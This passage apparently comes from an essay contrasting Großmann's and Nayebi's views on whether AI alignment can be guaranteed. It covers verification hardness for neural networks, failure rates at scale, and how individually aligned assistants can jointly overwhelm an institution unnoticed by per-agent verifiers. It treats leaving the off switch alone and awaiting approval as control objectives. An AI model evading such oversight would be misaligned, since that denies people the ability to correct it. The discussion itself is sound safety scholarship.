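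Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more pessimistic and argues that alignment has no fixed target. People disagree about values, their values change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Even with a fixed target, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it wherever people use it. Großmann cites hardness results for programs in general and for particular kinds of network. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, and far harder for one idealised type of transformer. Rare failures also add up. An agent that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about 1,000 times in a million, and 3,000 test runs without a failure are barely enough to rule out that failure rate.

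The phrase "not solvable" in the title refers to guarantees across open-ended conditions. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. This is close to Nayebi's position on the mathematics.

Großmann and Nayebi differ more on what a successful guarantee would achieve. Großmann's third argument is that systems which are each aligned can still cause harm together. One example is a public body that can cope with comments and applications only because they take time to write. Suppose a million citizens each ask an assistant to draft an objection to a planning proposal. Every assistant could satisfy all five of Nayebi's objectives by waiting for approval, leaving its off switch alone, telling the truth,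 having almost no impact by itself and doing its task well. The planning office would still be unable to read all the objections, and a verifier that examined one assistant at a time would not detect the problem.

This argument doesn't depend on undecidability and would still apply if verification were easy. Großmann wants more effort spent on monitoring AI's effects on society, helping institutions adapt, and holding people accountable for the agents they deploy. These priorities are compatible with a short list of objectives about control, and Nayebi's guarantee of a good outcome also depends on a vigilant person at the off switch.
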